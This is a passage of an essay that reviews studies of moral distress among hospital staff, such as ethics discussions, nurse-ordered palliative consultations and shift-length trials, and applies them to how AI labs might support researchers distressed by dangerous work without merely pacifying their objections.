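The two randomised trials that reported a reduction both tested courses for nurses in Iran. A trial of narrative writing found no change. *Effects of ethics communication in health care* (Brännström, Isaksson and Fischer Grönlund, 2025) also found none. It randomised whole wards in Sweden, where five held organised ethics discussions and four did not. Only 58 people completed all three questionnaires over six months, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

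Only one of the 32 studies aimed mainly to remove a cause of distress. In it, an American hospital changed its policy so that nurses could ask for a palliative care consultation without going through a doctor. This gave nurses some authority they had lacked, which is close to what Mr Jones's nurses needed. The study was not among the eight that reported a significant reduction in distress, but Lang-Illievich and colleagues say that the approach has barely been tested, not that it fails.

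*Implementation of the Dementia Isolation Toolkit in long-term care* shows why support may not be enough. Three care homes adopted a set of tools to help staff isolate residents humanely during the pandemic. Distress among the 23 staff who took part did not change. In interviews, they blamed public health orders and staff shortages, which the toolkit could not change.

A lab that offers counselling should therefore expect modest results at best. The counsellor should work for an outside organisation and report nothing about individuals to the employer, since few people would discuss resigning with someone who might tell their manager. Peer groups might let worried staff find out that they are not alone, which counselling can't do. These groups would be less useful if a manager attended, as Oppenheimer did at Robert Wilson's meeting.

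### Does relief only help people continue?

Some critics would object even to successful counselling. If a researcher is distressed because her lab is doing something dangerous, therapy may help her sleep and return to the same work. The lab keeps a skilled employee, the danger stays the same, and she has lost a feeling that might have led her to object or leave. Of the 32 hospital programmes, 31 are open to this criticism because they mainly helped staff cope with constraints that remained in place.

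Many people argue that exhaustion impairs judgment. The review *Moral distress among acute mental health nurses* warns that burnout can increase hospital errors. Better evidence comes from a trial by Christopher Landrigan and colleagues published in 2004, in which junior doctors in intensive care made 36 per cent more serious errors on a traditional schedule with very long shifts than on one with shorter shifts. But when Landrigan's team tested shorter shifts in six children's intensive care units, in a study published in 2020, errors rose, apparently because each doctor had more patients. A lab that sends testers on leave without hiring more could also see more errors, because the remaining testers would have more work.

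Spencer Greenberg, speaking to 80,000 Hours about people who worry about catastrophe, said that alertness prepares the body for drastic action but is unhealthy as a permanent state. Olympic athletes don't train at their limit every day, even if winning is all they care about.

This is a good argument for rest, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A rested researcher may make a clearer case against a launch, or she may build the next model faster. None of these studies measured whether people objected more, or more effectively, after they felt better.

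A lab could check whether its support for distressed staff is helping by tracking anonymous distress scores alongside how many concerns staff raise and what happens to those concerns. If distress falls while people keep raising concerns and some decisions change, the support is probably helping. If distress and objections both fall and decisions stay the same, staff may only have become used to the work. Researchers at the University of Manchester call the outward signs of ethics without the substance "compliance theatre", and a popular counselling service could become part of it.

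Employers should help distressed staff, even if that makes them less angry. Distress is a poor way to control a dangerous technology because it wears out the people who feel it most and leaves calmer colleagues to continue the work. But a lab that pays for therapy while refusing to let anyone question a launch date has chosen the cheapest response and left the cause of the distress in place.
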